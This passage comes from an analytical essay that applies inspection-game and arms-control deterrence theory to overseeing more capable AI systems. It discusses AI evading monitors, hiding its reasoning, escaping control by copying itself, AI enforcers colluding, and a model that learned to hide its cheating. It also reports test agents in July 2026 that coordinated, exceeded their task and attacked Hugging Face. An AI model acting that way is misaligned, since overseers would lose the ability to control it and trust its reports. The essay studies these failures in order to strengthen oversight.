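| Decision 50%, 90% at the other steps | 36% | 52 |
| 99% at every step | 96% | 2,194 |

Perfect detection raises the limit by only 70, while a government that is equally likely to hesitate or act lowers it by 120. Improving inspection therefore does little if the inspectee doubts that the penalty would be imposed. All four steps must also fit within the response window.

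Deterrence depends on how likely the inspectee thinks the penalty is. A government that would certainly respond will not deter a violator that expects it to do nothing.

### What happened to four violators

In *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements*, Koch, Scheber and Guthe (2018) studied known violations, including those by the Soviet Union, Iraq and North Korea. They acknowledge that this selection is skewed because it leaves out states that inspection deterred, but add that agreements nobody ever violated are rare. The cases can still show where the response broke down.

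| Case | What others detected, and when | What followed | Did the violator keep its gain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk | In July 1983, a large early-warning radar deep inside the country, where the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty did not allow one | Six years of American demands that Moscow dismantle it | No. Moscow agreed to dismantle it in September 1989 |
| Iraq | In 1991, a nuclear weapons programme that Iraq had denied, and in 1995, proof that it had made biological weapons | Inspections, economic sanctions, air strikes in 1998 and an invasion in 2003 | No. UN inspectors and Iraq itself destroyed nearly all the weapons, and the regime fell |
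| North Korea | In the early 1990s, breaches of its nuclear agreements, and in 2002, a secret uranium enrichment programme | Offers of aid, talks and sanctions | Yes. It tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and had carried out six tests by 2017 |
| Russia | By 2014, a ground-launched cruise missile that the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty banned | Protests, plans for a new American missile, and American withdrawal from the treaty in 2019 | Yes |

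The Krasnoyarsk radar is the clearest success. One of its buildings was about 270 feet tall, and Soviet officials expected American satellites to find the radar. According to Russian accounts, they built it anyway because they thought Washington would treat it as a minor technical violation. Deterrence failed because they misjudged how Washington would respond.

Washington imposed no penalty specifically for the radar, but it refused every compromise. Moscow offered to stop building if the United States stopped work on radars in Greenland and Britain, then to remove the equipment but leave the buildings, and then to turn the site into an international space centre. Koch and colleagues credit the outcome mainly to American persistence and partly to Mikhail Gorbachev, who wanted better relations with the West and tighter control of his military. One case can't show whether persistence would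 have worked on his predecessors. Such radars also took five to seven years to build, which gave diplomacy time to work.

Even then, Washington didn't carry out its main diplomatic threat. In March 1987, President Reagan said that compliance with past agreements was essential for any future ones. Nine months later, he signed the INF Treaty while the radar was still standing. As Iklé had predicted, the new treaty mattered more to the government than punishing the old violation.

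In Iraq, the response was strong because the country had just lost a war. UN inspectors supervised the destruction of more than 38,000 chemical munitions. But Iraq had also destroyed weapons secretly, so it could not prove they were gone. Meanwhile, support for enforcement weakened, partly because some permanent members of the Security Council wanted to resume the oil trade.

Roberts reports that American leaders hinted that sanctions would remain until Saddam Hussein lost power, even if inspectors declared Iraq free of banned weapons. If Saddam believed this, he would expect sanctions whether or not he complied, so V would be close to L and the deterrence threshold close to 100 percent. Harsh punishment deters only if complying is a way to avoid it, and in 2003 the United States and its allies imposed the heaviest possible penalty on a government that no longer had most of the weapons they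 were looking for.

North Korea's violations were detected well before it had a working weapon. Roberts says that many saw the 1994 agreement, which offered aid in return for compliance, as the only alternative to a war that neither China nor Russia would support. China had also called sanctions unacceptable, but the American negotiator, Robert Gallucci, credited them with helping to bring about the agreement. After its enrichment programme came to light, North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and tested a weapon while talks continued. Washington responded with sanctions and further concessions, but by then North Korea had a weapon to discourage any military response.

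Russia denied that its missile existed. In 2015, American officials were considering economic and military responses but took no public action. When the United States finally left the treaty, it regained the right to build the kind of missile Russia already had. Inspections under the treaty had ended in 2001, so the verification system that had worked well for the original missiles could not help with the new one.

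### When the inspectee is stronger than the punisher

In all four cases, the main punisher was at least roughly as strong as the violator. Against a far more capable AI, the response could fail for several reasons, and each needs a different remedy.

Humans may be unable to detect the violation. In that case they need better monitoring, because neither a heavier penalty nor a firmer government would help.

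Humans may also detect something suspicious but be unable to prove that it is a violation. When Soviet diplomats claimed that the Krasnoyarsk radar tracked satellites, American experts could reject this because they knew that a satellite-tracking radar would face upwards and would not need to be so large. If an AI explained an unusual computation or data transfer, investigators might not know enough to test its explanation. People who depended on the AI would also have a motive to accept the explanation. Roberts observes that other governments must often have found it easier to dispute American evidence than to act on it.

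Humans could instead put the burden of proof on the AI and treat anything it can't explain as a violation. This removes the advantage of a clever excuse, but an AI that had complied might be unable to prove it, as Iraq was. Punishing that AI would reduce its reason to comply.

In other cases, humans may have proof and the means to respond but not dare to act. This happens when C exceeds the harm from letting the violation pass. If an AI runs hospitals and payment systems, for example, shutting it down might cause 140 units of harm when the violation causes only 100. Backup systems that reduced the harm from a shutdown to 60 would make the threat credible again. They would have to be ready before the violation, and the AI would have to know that they worked.

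Finally, humans may be unable to act, perhaps because the AI has copied itself to computers they don't control. Courage and backup systems would not help then. Humans would have to act earlier, while they can still stop it, which means treating a smaller violation as serious before anyone has seen its full consequences.

A more capable inspectee can exploit all of these weaknesses at once. If it reduces the chance of success at each of the four steps from 90 to 70 percent, p falls from 66 to 24 percent, and the largest gain at which a penalty of 90 still deters a violation falls from 172 to 28.

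### Enforcement by other AI systems

Another AI as capable as the violator might succeed where humans cannot, by recognising a false explanation, acting quickly and perhaps blocking an escape. It might also take over the violator's work, so that humans would lose less by enforcing the penalty.

But an enforcer that can punish a violation may not be willing to. The permanent members of the Security Council were far stronger than Iraq, yet some preferred trading in its oil to enforcing the rules. An AI enforcer would likewise act only if it did better by acting than by letting the violation pass. The rival superintelligences in Thompson's paper restrain one another only because humans can move their production from one superintelligence to another, not because the rivals punish one another. Thompson accepts that this protection disappears if the rivals collude.

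Suppose humans reward an enforcer with 10 for stopping a violation worth 100 to the violator. The violator can offer the enforcer 20 to ignore the violation and still gain 80. Raising the reward to 100 would make such a bribe unprofitable, but humans may not be able to offer that much when the gain is vast.

However, the violator's promise is also hard to believe, because a violator that succeeds completely no longer needs the enforcer and has no reason to pay. An enforcer that foresees this would refuse. In a related argument, the economist Joshua Gans suggested in 2018 that an AI bent on making paperclips might hold back from seizing every resource, because it would have to delegate the work to other AIs that it might be unable to control. This protection is lost against the AI in Thompson's paper, which is assumed to be strong enough to control its subordinates.

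The problem of broken promises also disappears if the enforcer shares the violator's aims, because it then gains from the violation without any reward from the violator. Shared aims are most likely if the two are copies of one model or were trained similarly. Adding more enforcers of that kind would help little, just as a second inspection method adds nothing if it misses the same violations as the first.

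Someone must also make sure the enforcers do their job. Humans can punish or replace an enforcer that is much weaker than the violator, but that enforcer may be unable to stop the violation. An enforcer strong enough to stop it may be too strong for humans to punish.

Humans could check a slightly more capable AI, which would check another slightly more capable than itself, and so on up to the strongest system. No overseer would then have to control a system far more capable than itself. But if each of five links in this chain works 90 percent of the time, the whole chain works only 59 percent of the time. Several independent chains would do better if the AI systems in different chains did not fail for the same reasons.

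Several AI systems of similar strength could also check one another, with none in charge. Each could then fear punishment by the rest, even if none feared humans. This could prevent any one system from seizing control, but the systems would enforce whatever rules suited them. They would protect humans only if at least some of them wanted to, or if humans could still offer enough of them something they would lose by allowing the violation.

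## What detection is worth when nobody is punished

Humans can still use inspection to learn of a violation, even if it doesn't deter a far more capable AI. People install smoke detectors to learn of a fire while they can still put it out, even though the detectors don't prevent fires. The value of the information depends on what humans can do with it.

### A decision with no penalty in it

Suppose humans run an AI system and think there is a 10 percent chance that it is carrying out a violation. If the violation succeeds, they lose 100. They can halt the system, which stops any violation but loses them 20 in work. With no further information they should continue, because they would lose 10 on average instead of a certain 20.

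Now suppose the humans can inspect first. The inspection raises an alarm 50 percent of the time if the AI is violating and 5 percent of the time if it isn't. They halt the system after an alarm and otherwise let it run.

| What happens | Probability | Loss | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation, alarm, halt | 5% | 20 | 1.0 |
| Violation, no alarm | 5% | 100 | 5.0 |
| No violation, false alarm, halt | 4.5% | 20 | 0.9 |
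| No violation, no alarm | 85.5% | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | | 6.9 |

Inspection reduces the expected loss from 10 to 6.9, so it is worth 3.1. As long as the chance of a violation is 10 percent, that value doesn't depend on how much the AI would gain or whether it expects a penalty.

If a halt stops only a share s of violations, the inspection is worth 5s − 1.9, so halts must work at least 38 percent of the time to justify it. If a halt can't work, perhaps because the violation is already complete, humans do best to continue regardless of what the inspection finds, and inspection doesn't reduce their expected loss of 10.

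Information is also worthless if it can't change the decision. In this example, halting is worthwhile when the chance of a violation is above 20 percent. If humans start from a 1 percent chance, an alarm raises it to only about 9 percent, so they should continue anyway. If they start from 50 percent, the chance is still about 34 percent when no alarm sounds, so they should halt anyway. Inspection helps only if the initial chance is between about 2 and 32 percent. Near the top of that range, it lets humans keep using a system they would otherwise have shut down.

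Humans also have to know roughly how good the inspection is. Suppose the AI has learned to evade it, so that a violation sets off the alarm only 5 percent of the time, no more often than compliance does. Humans who still trust the alarm lose 10.5 on average, which is worse than not inspecting.

### Stopping the attempt

In *Deterrence and Defense* (1961), the political scientist Glenn Snyder distinguished deterrence by punishment from deterrence by denial. Punishment threatens an attacker with losses afterwards, while denial makes the attack likely to fail. A bank robber may stay away because he fears prison or because he expects the safe to be empty.

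Halting an AI after an alarm is a form of denial. If the halt imposes no loss, the deterrence threshold is 1, so an AI that can try for free will try. But attempts usually cost something, such as computing time that the AI could have spent on its aims within the rules. If an attempt costs e, complying is at least as good as violating when

p ≥ 1 − e/(W − V).

If success is worth 100 units more to the AI than compliance and an attempt uses up 40 units, stopping 60 percent of attempts deters it. If an attempt uses up only 1 unit, humans must stop 99 percent. The same calculation produced the 99.97 percent threshold for nuclear smugglers who risked only the cost of the attempt. Denial therefore fails to deter when the gain is vast, much as a fixed penalty does.

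Unlike a penalty, denial protects humans even when it doesn't deter. If humans stop 90 percent of attempts, an AI that tries anyway has only a 10 percent chance of success.

Denial is weak because the AI can try again. If the AI loses nothing by failing and humans change nothing, ten attempts that each have a 10 percent chance of success give it a 65 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If humans instead learn enough from each failure to halve the next attempt's chance of success, the chance that any attempt succeeds stays below about 19 percent, however often the AI tries.

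### When neither side commits

The 10 percent chance of a violation was an assumption. If inspectors and the parties they inspect respond to each other, the violation rate depends on how much the inspectors value catching a violation.

Suppose an inspection costs the inspector k, and catching a violator is worth r. An inspectee who violates gains G and keeps it, but loses F if inspected. Each side chooses without seeing the other's choice. If a share x of inspectees violate, an inspection is worth xr − k on average, so the inspector gains from inspecting only when x is above k/r. As with the ticketless passenger, the inspectee gains from violating only when inspectors check a share y below G/F.

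No fixed choice can last. If everyone complied, inspectors would stop inspecting. Everyone would then violate, inspectors would return, and everyone would comply again. The only equilibrium, a pair of rates that neither side gains by changing on its own, is

x = k/r and y = G/F.

When k = 1, r = 4, G = 4 and F = 10, inspectors check 40 percent of inspectees, and 25 percent violate. If the penalty F rises to 100, inspectors check only 4 percent, but 25 percent still violate.

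This is the paradox of penalties. *Penalty has no Impact on Crime* (Tsebelis, 1990) reached this conclusion, and *Penalty and Crime* (Tsebelis, 1993) reached it again with two other models, one in which neither side has full information about the other and one with more than two options to choose from. The solver and auditor studied by Agarwal and colleagues are in the same position, so a heavier penalty for bad answers reduced only the number of audits.

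The paradox holds only if the inspector gains nothing from the penalty. In the version of the game that Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe, the inspector collects the fine and loses whatever an undetected violator gains. Suppose an inspection costs 2 and finds half of all violations, the gain is 10 and the fine is 30. The violation rate is then 10 percent. Raising the fine to 70 reduces it to 5 percent, because each catch is worth more to the inspector. But an inspector funded by fines has a motive to invent violations, and humans would collect no fine from shutting down an AI.

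The paradox also requires that the inspector can't commit to an inspection rate. In Maschler's game, the inspector announces a rate and keeps to it even when violations become rare.

If the inspector can't commit, the way to reduce violations is to make inspections cheaper or catches more valuable. A catch's value can come entirely from the harm it prevents. In the example with the halt, an inspection is worth 3.1 when 10 percent of systems violate, so if it costs 3.1, the equilibrium violation rate is 10 percent, provided the penalty is large enough for constant inspection to deter. Halving the cost of an inspection would reduce the rate to about 6 percent, so better information can prevent violations even where heavier penalties can't.

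### How people play the game

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the paradox with 196 people at the University of Leipzig. Half were inspectees, who could steal money from each other, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. The others were inspectors, who could pay 5 points to check an inspectee and earned 10 for catching a thief. Everyone played 30 rounds with changing partners. The fine for being caught stealing was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 in the other 15. One group played with the low fine first, the other with the high fine first.

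With these payoffs, the equilibrium theft rate is 50 percent under both fines. The observed ranges in the table cover the middle half of the rounds.

| | Fine of 6 | Fine of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Theft, equilibrium | 50% | 50% |
| Theft, low fine first | 54–66% | 33–46% |
| Theft, high fine first | 64–72% | 44–52% |
| Inspection, equilibrium | 83% | 20% |
| Inspection, low fine first | 48–56% | 31–40% |
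| Inspection, high fine first | 54–64% | 42–56% |

The heavier fine reduced inspection by much less than the theory predicts, and it also reduced theft. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, adds that people learned only slowly in these situations. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?*, Rauhut (2015) instead raised the inspectors' reward in an experiment with 200 people. Theft fell as predicted, but inspection increased, when in equilibrium it should have stayed the same.

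Rauhut and Junker also simulated players with different amounts of randomness in their decisions. Players who calculated perfectly reproduced the equilibrium, while those whose decisions were about half random came close to the human results. Rauhut and Junker conclude that punishment deters people because people calculate imperfectly. The fit is suggestive, but the authors note that the simulated results depend on the kind of randomness they chose.

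Even a far more capable inspectee may respond to penalties, because the equilibrium holds only if both sides calculate well. The human inspectors checked too rarely when the fine was 6 and too often when it was 25, so a perfect calculator facing them would have stolen in every round under the low fine and in none under the high one. The penalty matters a great deal when the inspectors don't adjust fully to it, whether because of habit, slow learning or a rule they have committed to.

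Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulate 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors who, instead of calculating their best choice, sometimes copy a member of their own group who has done better. In an infinitely large population, the rates of violation and inspection would cycle, with an average violation rate of k/r whatever the penalty. In a finite population, chance eventually eliminates either violation or compliance. Violation usually dies out if the penalty is very heavy or barely above the gain, and is most likely to take over at penalties in between.

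The result for heavy penalties depends a lot on how the simulation is built. Ishikawa and Fontanari divide every difference in payoff by the largest one in the game to keep the probability of copying below 1. A heavier penalty for citizens therefore makes the inspectors slower to change their behaviour, and Ishikawa and Fontanari credit this slowness with suppressing crime. Real inspectors have no obvious reason to react more slowly when offenders face a larger fine.

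Their result for very small numbers of inspectors is more instructive. The inspectors then adapt much faster than the citizens, and the penalty no longer matters. If the violation rate starts below k/r, inspecting isn't worthwhile, so all the inspectors stop and violation spreads to everyone. If it starts above k/r, they all inspect and violation disappears. Inspectors in the model learn by copying one another, so once all have stopped, none can resume. Real inspectors could, but an agency whose budget depends on recent catches faces a similar risk. If its inspections help to reduce violations, it will catch fewer people and could lose the funding to continue.

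### When violation is certain

The model has an equilibrium with some violations and some inspections only if constant inspection would deter violations. If a violator keeps a gain larger than the penalty, even constant inspection does not deter, and every inspectee violates. The inspector then keeps inspecting if catching a violation is worth more than the inspection costs, and otherwise stops. Agarwal and colleagues derive the same two outcomes for their solver and auditor.

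Suppose a language model puts an error in every program because the reward for an answer that looks finished exceeds any penalty. An audit costs $5 and finds the error half the time, and correcting an error is worth $30. Each audit brings in $15 on average, so auditing is worthwhile even though the model never improves. It would not be worthwhile if each audit cost $20.

In their first small experiment, Agarwal and colleagues score each outcome by its value to the people overseeing training, separately from the rewards the models receive. A correct answer that the auditor leaves alone scores 1.0, a wrong answer that it flags scores 0.5, and a wrong answer that it misses scores −1.0. Flagging a wrong answer therefore improves the score by 1.5, whatever happens to the solver. Flagging a correct answer lowers the score by 1.3, so flagging every answer would be better than flagging none only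 if more than about 46 percent were wrong. The authors intend the scores mainly as a ranking, so the exact percentage means little.

If humans were certain that an AI would commit a violation causing 100 in harm, they also wouldn't need an inspection to decide whether to run it. They should halt it at a loss of 20, or never start it. Inspection could still show them when and how it would act.

Even if no penalty can deter an AI that wants the gain, the people who run AI systems are rarely certain whether a particular AI wants it. Inspection can help them find out, and it is most useful when they are unsure. But a clean result is weak evidence if the AI may be waiting for a better opportunity.

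### Making the violator hide

Inspectors who catch nobody can still slow a violator down, because hiding takes time and resources. Kolokoltsov and colleagues describe a game by Ferguson and Melolidakis in which a smuggler can pay to avoid capture. Suppose a cargo is worth 1, escaping costs 0.3, and a patrol meets half of all trips. The average trip then earns 0.85, so the patrol cuts the smuggler's earnings by 15 percent without capturing the smuggler or stopping the trade.

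Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, apply this idea to states that might secretly train a forbidden AI model. They assume that such a state might spend billions of dollars to evade detection, so they argue that verification and enforcement should aim to raise the cost of a violation by several orders of magnitude, for instance by making a forbidden training run take more than a hundred times as long. They add that weaker measures could still be useful, especially in combination.

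One way to impose such a delay is to account for how a data centre uses its chips. The operator keeps a register of the work, and a verifier checks it. The operator then has to show that too few unexplained chip-hours remain for a forbidden run. Suppose the run would take 40 days on all the chips. If the verifier can account for 90 percent of the chip-hours, the run would take 400 days on the rest, and at 99 percent it would take 4,000 days, or about 11 years.

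Two tenfold delays can also combine into a hundredfold delay. Scher and Thiergart suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips, for instance by letting 128 chips exchange data freely with each other but hardly at all with chips outside the group. This leaves enough capacity to run a text model for users but makes it very inefficient to train a large one. If the limit made training ten times slower and the verifier could account for 90 percent of the chip-hours, the run would again take 4,000 days. But the delays multiply only if the violator must overcome both obstacles, and a state with enough smuggled chips in a secret building would avoid both.

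Algorithmic progress also shortens the delay. If the computing needed for a given result halves every year, and the violator can adopt improvements during the run, the 11 years become about three. Scher and Thiergart list such progress among the main difficulties of verification.

Tamper-evident seals and cameras can reveal that somebody has interfered with a chip, but Scher and Thiergart say they need enforcement behind them. An enclosure that destroys the chip when opened, however, keeps the violator from using the chip even if nobody responds.

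A far more capable AI might also have to hide, for instance by spreading forbidden work in small pieces among permitted tasks and keeping its plans out of any text that overseers read. Both would slow it down and give humans more time to respond. But a hundredfold slowdown matters less if the work is quick. It would stretch an hour's work to about four days, which helps only if humans have a reason to look then. The AI may also get better at hiding as it becomes more capable, so humans can't assume that the delay will last.

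### Learning how violations happen

When inspectors detect a violation, they learn about a method that they may have missed before. After inspectors uncovered Iraq's hidden nuclear weapons programme in 1991, the IAEA concluded that its usual checks concentrated too much on the material and sites that states declared. In 1997, it approved the Additional Protocol, which states can adopt to give inspectors more information and wider access. What inspectors learned in Iraq could therefore help them in states that had done nothing wrong, whether or not anyone punished Iraq.

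AI systems make this kind of learning easier in one respect, because many copies of one model may run at once. Suppose a model violates when it can, 1,000 copies each make one attempt, and inspectors have a 1 percent chance of detecting each attempt. That chance would hardly deter a copy that cared only about its own fate. But the chance of detecting at least one attempt is above 99.99 percent, and inspectors can learn about the other 999 copies from that one detection. If the attempts are small and reversible, humans can then withdraw or retrain the model before it does much damage.

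This doesn't help if the copies coordinate and only one of them makes an attempt, since the chance of detection is then 1 percent. False alarms are also a problem. With a false-alarm rate of one in a thousand, 1,000 innocent copies have a 63 percent chance of setting off at least one alarm. Inspectors would need a reliable way to investigate alarms before drawing conclusions about every copy.

Caught violations can also be used for training. Agarwal and colleagues base rewards on the whole exchange, including whether the auditor checked the answer and found the error, not just the final answer. When trained alone, the solver declined nearly every problem, but training it with the auditor avoided this. On LiveCodeBench, a separate set of programming problems, the jointly trained models also hallucinated 32 percent less than models trained with a fixed right-or-wrong reward.

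A model trained against detected violations may learn to hide them instead of stopping. In 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalized a model during training for showing an intention to cheat in its written reasoning. The model learned to hide the intention but continued to cheat. Training against detected violations can therefore remove the signal that revealed them. Using the violations to repair the software that the model exploited, or to decide whether to deploy the model, carries less of this risk.

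### Removing the violators

Inspection can also change which AI systems survive. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, by Aydin Mohseni, models a population of AI variants that spread in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned variant leaves a share x of its resources to humans, and a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned variant with probability q and remove a fraction σ of its resources.

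An aligned variant keeps 1 − x, and a misaligned one keeps 1 − σq on average. Misaligned variants therefore spread when

σq < x.

If aligned variants leave humans 10 percent and a misaligned variant loses half its resources when detected, the result depends on the detection rate.

| Detection rate | Average loss to misaligned variants | Misaligned variants |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | spread |
| 20% | 10% | neither gain nor lose ground |
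| 40% | 20% | die out |

These detection rates are far below those needed to deter a violation with a vast gain. The gain doesn't appear in the condition because the loss only has to slow the spread of the misaligned variants, which don't have to expect it or care about it. The loss can come from developers who retire a variant or customers who leave it, as well as from monitors. If developers delete a variant on detection, σ is 1, and a 10 percent detection rate is enough to stop the variant from becoming more common.

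The condition becomes harder to meet if aligned variants are more generous. If they leave humans 60 percent of their resources, the expected loss from detection must be at least 60 percent. The condition also applies only to violations that a variant repeats as it spreads, because a variant that needs just one decisive success doesn't have to outgrow the others.

Monitoring can also weaken as misaligned variants spread. If the monitors come from the same population, some will be misaligned and will presumably not report violations. In the 40 percent row of the table, misaligned variants die out if they make up less than half of the population, but above half they take over because too few honest monitors remain. Mohseni therefore recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they watch.

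Detection may also become harder as systems become more capable. In one of Mohseni's simulations, monitors that were all trustworthy would detect about 82 percent of misaligned variants at the lowest level of capability and less than 1 percent at a level a thousand times higher. Selection then works against humans, and average human welfare eventually falls below its level before AI. This happens three quarters of the way along the simulated path of rising capability if the mix of variants stays fixed, and less than a third of the way if selection is fast. He chose these numbers for illustration, but they show how much the benefit of removing violators depends on detection keeping pace with capability.

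Removal also selects for variants that hide well. Suppose 80 percent of the misaligned variants are clumsy, with a 50 percent chance of detection in each round of inspection, and 20 percent are stealthy, with a 5 percent chance. If developers delete every variant they detect, only 18 percent of the misaligned variants remain after five rounds, but about 86 percent of those are stealthy. The next round would detect only about 11 percent of them, compared with 41 percent in the first round. A round that finds nothing is then much weaker evidence that no misaligned variants remain.

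## Detection as a warning to others

An inspector who catches a violation can warn others. Even if the inspector cannot impose a penalty and has already halted the system, the warning may help someone who runs a similar one. Its value depends on who hears it, whether they believe it and whether they can still act.

| Who hears the warning | What they could do | What may prevent it |
|---|---|---|
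| Other overseers, in the same company or elsewhere | Look for the same behaviour in their own systems, fix the same weakness, or halt | Nobody passes the warning on, or it lacks the details they need |
| Governments | Demand records, set rules, order a halt | They doubt the evidence or fear falling behind a rival |
| The public | Stop buying, put pressure on governments | They forget quickly or distrust the source |
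| Later negotiators | Insist on inspections that would have caught the violation | The two sides disagree about what happened |
| Other AI systems | Refuse to help the violator, or report it | They share its aims, or conclude that violating is safe |

### The attack of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks without supervision at each step, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents ran on OpenAI's models, and OpenAI was testing how well they could exploit flaws in software. It had tried to keep them off the internet and apart from each other. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research later investigated. They reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents had communicated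 on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. They mostly wanted to find out how the test would score them.

The dates come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI sees agents using the message board and reaching the internet without permission |
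| 5 July | OpenAI's security staff respond to an outage that the agents caused. The leaders of the response do not realise that agents have been communicating |
| 11–13 July | Agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19 July | A security alert at OpenAI flags suspicious activity, and the next day investigators connect it to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible |
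| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report, and the outside investigators publish theirs |

OpenAI had a warning six weeks before the attack, but it did not reach the people who could have used it. The company concedes that it should have responded faster to some early signs. Its alert came six days after the attack ended. By then Hugging Face had already told the public about the attack, which probably helped OpenAI's investigators work out what their agents had done.

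### What one copy reveals about the rest

Copies of a model share the same weights, so a violation by one is evidence about the others. Suppose an overseer elsewhere thinks there is a 10 percent chance that its own AI is committing a violation, and halting is worthwhile above 20 percent, as in the earlier example. If the overseer learns that another copy of the same model has committed a violation in similar conditions, it might raise its estimate to 80 percent and halt the system. If the violator was a different company's model, the overseer might raise its estimate only to 15 percent. It should then keep the system running, but the value of the inspection in that example rises from 3.1 to 5.15. A warning can therefore be useful even if it only leads an overseer to inspect more carefully.

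The July attack gives some idea of how alike the copies were. Of the 533 agents that had used the message board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 percent joined. An inspector who had watched one of them, picked at random, would probably have seen it join. But some agents refused on ethical grounds, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data.

When OpenAI later repeated the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, their tendency to break into infrastructure fell, in some cases by a hundredfold or more. The attack was therefore strong evidence about other copies in the same kind of test, but much weaker evidence about the copies that customers use. It was also evidence about more than one model, because agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol took part, although an unreleased research model did most of the damage.

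### Acting together

Some responses work only if enough parties join in. A laboratory that stops training alone may fall behind its rivals. In such cases, a moderate rise in each party's willingness to act can make the response much more likely to happen. Suppose a response needs 6 of 10 parties, and each acts independently of the others. If each has a 50 percent chance of acting, there is a 38 percent chance that at least six will act. If each has an 80 percent chance, that rises to 97 percent.

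A public finding can raise that willingness by changing what each party expects the others to do. Suppose there are ten parties, and the response succeeds if a party joins and at least five of the other nine do too. For that party, joining is 10 better than staying out if the response succeeds and 10 worse if too few others join, so it should join if it thinks success is more likely than not. If it thinks each of the others will join with probability 30 percent, the chance of success is 10 percent and it stays out. If it thinks that probability is 80 percent, the chance of success is 98 percent and it joins. The evidence and the preferences may be the same in both cases. After a private warning, a party may doubt that the others know. A public announcement removes this doubt, though each party may still wonder whether the others will take the news seriously.

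This works only for parties that want the response to happen and cannot benefit from it without taking part. Parties that a violation does not threaten tend to stay out, as Roberts found of states. If four of the ten parties will never act, the remaining six must all act. If each has a four-fifths chance of acting, that happens only 26 percent of the time.

### Refusing to deal with a known violator

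Third parties can also punish a violator by refusing to do business with it. The economic historian Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants of the eleventh century who entrusted goods to agents in distant Mediterranean ports. In Greif's account, the merchants shared news by letter, and none of them would hire an agent who had cheated another.

Suppose an agent can steal goods worth 5, and future work for each of 20 merchants is worth 1 to him. If only the victim dismisses him, he loses 1, so theft pays even if discovery is certain. If all 20 refuse to hire him, he loses 20, so a chance of discovery above 25 percent deters him. The threat is credible because an agent whom nobody else will hire has little to lose by cheating again, so even a merchant he has not stolen from does better to hire someone else.

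Merchants who hardly know each other need someone to keep a record of who has cheated. Paul Milgrom, Douglass North and Barry Weingast described such a system in a 1990 model of the medieval Champagne fairs. Before making a deal, a trader pays a private judge to find out whether the other party has an unpaid judgment against him. Traders ask because only those who have asked can later bring a complaint. If the judge awards damages and the cheat doesn't pay, the judge records this, and later traders learn of it when they ask. The judge can't force cheats to pay, but they do so because they want to keep trading.

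A similar record could cover AI companies. A cloud provider might refuse computing power to a developer that had hidden an incident, and an insurer might refuse to cover it. Models are harder to track, because a developer can retrain or rename one, and several of the agents in July invented their own names. The record would have to identify a model by its weights, and someone would have to judge how much retraining makes it a different model.

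Other AI systems might also refuse to deal with a violator, but in July the refusals didn't stop the attack, because so many agents joined it. OpenAI concluded that its agents were not careful enough about whom they worked with, and it is training them to distrust unauthorised instructions. Even a complete boycott would matter only to a violator that still wanted something from those boycotting it.

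### What followed

The clearest effects were inside OpenAI. The company locked away the weights of the research model, paused training of the latest models it intended to release, and began requiring software to monitor the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in training or tests. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI addestra l'AI senza Internet dopo le evasioni degli agenti* puts the pause at two weeks. Even here the attack was not the only cause, since OpenAI says it strengthened its safeguards partly because of what its forthcoming model, Astra, could do.

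Other laboratories then reported their own incidents. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that its models had breached three organisations during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* also names Google among the companies that have reported misbehaviour. The timing suggests that OpenAI's disclosure prompted others to search their records or publish what they already knew, but Anthropic may have been investigating anyway.

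Some official action was clearly a response to the attack. In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI over the breach, and a United Nations scientific panel made the incident the subject of its first thematic brief. An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating several AI companies, but Axios reported that this investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the attack, so it may not have been a response.

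Reuters also reported in September that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The attack may have made OpenAI less willing to release a model with that fault, but no published evidence shows whether it did.

The warning did not prevent another incident. In September, a model in training at OpenAI gained limited access to the internet and contacted an outside chatbot. This time, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*, the company's monitoring software noticed. OpenAI was already monitoring many training runs before July, and the July agents escaped notice partly because they were taking part in tests, which it did not monitor. The July warning may therefore not be why the company detected the September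 incident.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer, and hours later it announced a second pause in training. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports the two announcements together, whereas Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* attributes the pause to the incident in training.

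OpenAI resumed training on 1 October. Later that month, it announced that it would train its most capable models without internet access until its safeguards improved, a step Anthropic had already taken. OpenAI had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity linked to its agents, according to UA.News' *OpenAI resumes AI training without internet access*. By November it had a central system that can stop any research model within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, it blocks requests to the most advanced models until it recovers.

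Governments did less. Condon reports that President Donald Trump agreed with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, then said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. The companies changed how they train models, but the second pause lasted about a week, and no agreement to slow down followed. If a slowdown needed 6 of 10 parties, the July warning did not bring that many together.

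### Warnings that people ignore
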